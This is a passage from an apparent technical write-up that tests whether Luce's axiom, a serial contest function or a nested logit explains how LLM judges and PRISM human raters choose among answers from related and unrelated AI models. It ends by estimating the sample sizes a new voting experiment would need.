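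Under the serial function, adding a third answer can change the odds between the other two, which Luce's axiom rules out, so the function might seem to explain these results. In the three-model example, adding DeepSeek to a choice between Carbon and Granite raises Carbon's odds over Granite from 3.20 to 3.46. This shift of 0.08 in log-odds is close in size to the pooled result.

But this shift comes only from DeepSeek's position in the ranking, because the serial function uses only each answer's strength. If U and S2 are equally strong, exchanging them leaves every number in the formula unchanged, so the predicted shift is zero even though S2 resembles S1. A clear similarity effect within prompts would therefore count equally against the serial function and Luce's axiom.

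Bakshi and colleagues also compared S2 with a randomly chosen unrelated model, and the average shift was again +0.10. On its own, that result could have come from a difference in strength under the serial function, which is why the matched comparison is important. The match was approximate because they had to choose the closest of a few models. They used two judges' scores to choose the model, but the average shift for the other two judges was also +0.10.

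### The nested logit

The nested logit, a standard model of choice in economics, does allow for similarity. It puts related options in a group, called a nest, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. For S1 and S2 in one nest and T outside it, the nest has a combined strength of

N = (s_1^(1/λ) + s_2^(1/λ))^λ

T wins with probability s_T/(s_T + N). The siblings divide the remaining probability in proportion to s_1^(1/λ) and s_2^(1/λ). If λ = 1, this is Luce's axiom. A smaller λ means that the siblings are closer substitutes. If all three strengths are equal, the results are:

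| λ | S1 | S2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Limit as λ approaches 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last row is the bus example. When the siblings are equally strong, the log-odds of T over S1 shift by (1 − λ) ln 2 from their value under Luce's axiom. The pooled shift of +0.10 corresponds to λ of about 0.86, and the within-prompt shift of +0.03 to about 0.96.

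In the nested logit, if only S1 and S2 are on the menu, S1's odds are (s_1/s_2)^(1/λ), so 1/λ is the decisiveness multiplier k. The earlier multiplier of 1.26 for two sizes of one model then implies a λ of 0.79 and a menu shift of about 0.14. So λ alone could explain both why battles between siblings are unusually lopsided and why siblings take votes from each other.

The judges' choices support only part of this account. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a nested logit that also allowed for favoured positions and random errors. On three-answer menus, λ was below 1 in seven of eight combinations of judge and sibling type, and five of the seven intervals excluded 1. But when Claude Haiku 5.5 judged siblings that were different sizes of one model, λ was 1.21, outside the range the nested logit allows. In that case, the larger sibling took votes from the outsider instead of from the smaller sibling.

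When Bakshi and colleagues estimated λ from pairs and applied it to three-answer menus, the predictions were worse than those from Luce's axiom for three of the four judges. The nested logit can represent a similarity effect, but one value of λ does not describe how these judges chose from both pairs and three-answer menus.

### What human choices could settle

PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, includes ratings from 1,396 people who saw up to four answers on one screen and scored each from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues used 7,990 of these sets of answers, produced by 21 models from late 2023, and treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice.

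People's ratings of answers from related models on the same menu tended to be high or low together. After adjusting for each model's average rating, the correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for different sizes of a model and 0.33 for other models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. We would expect this if related models share some of their luck, which could produce a similarity effect.

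The evidence from the choices themselves is less clear. When the menu included a sibling of S1 that was another version of the same model, the log-odds of choosing an outsider over S1 were 0.17 higher, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.39. The shifts were close to zero when the sibling was a different size of the same model or another model from the same lab. Only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed a clear effect, at +0.40. This comparison did not match the sibling with an equally strong unrelated model, so a difference in strength could contribute to the result.

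PRISM's menus of three and four answers could also provide a first test of the serial function, since many combine models of different strength. An analyst could fit the Luce and serial formulas to half the participants and compare their predictions for the other half. But the analyst could not repeat the within-prompt comparison, because each participant wrote a new prompt and so different people did not choose among the same answers.

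A new experiment could show each set of answers to many people, both in pairs and in larger menus. Votes on the pairs would give the strengths for each formula without assuming that Arena's ratings apply to these prompts. Votes on menus with one strong answer and three weaker, unrelated ones would then test the serial function. The experiment would need well over the 60 votes calculated earlier, because the pairwise strengths would be uncertain and differ between prompts.

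Voters could also rank all the answers instead of choosing one, which would provide more information per voter. *A contest success function for rankings* (Vesperoni, 2013) extends contest functions to rankings, including those in which several contestants share a place. Its function assumes a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it could serve as the baseline without a similarity effect.

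Testing for an effect of similarity requires comparing menus that include a sibling with menus that replace the sibling with an equally strong, unrelated answer. If each of the three answers gets about a third of the votes, detecting a shift of +0.10 at two standard errors takes about 4,800 votes on each kind of menu. Detecting a shift of +0.03, the judges' average within prompts, would take about 53,000 on each.
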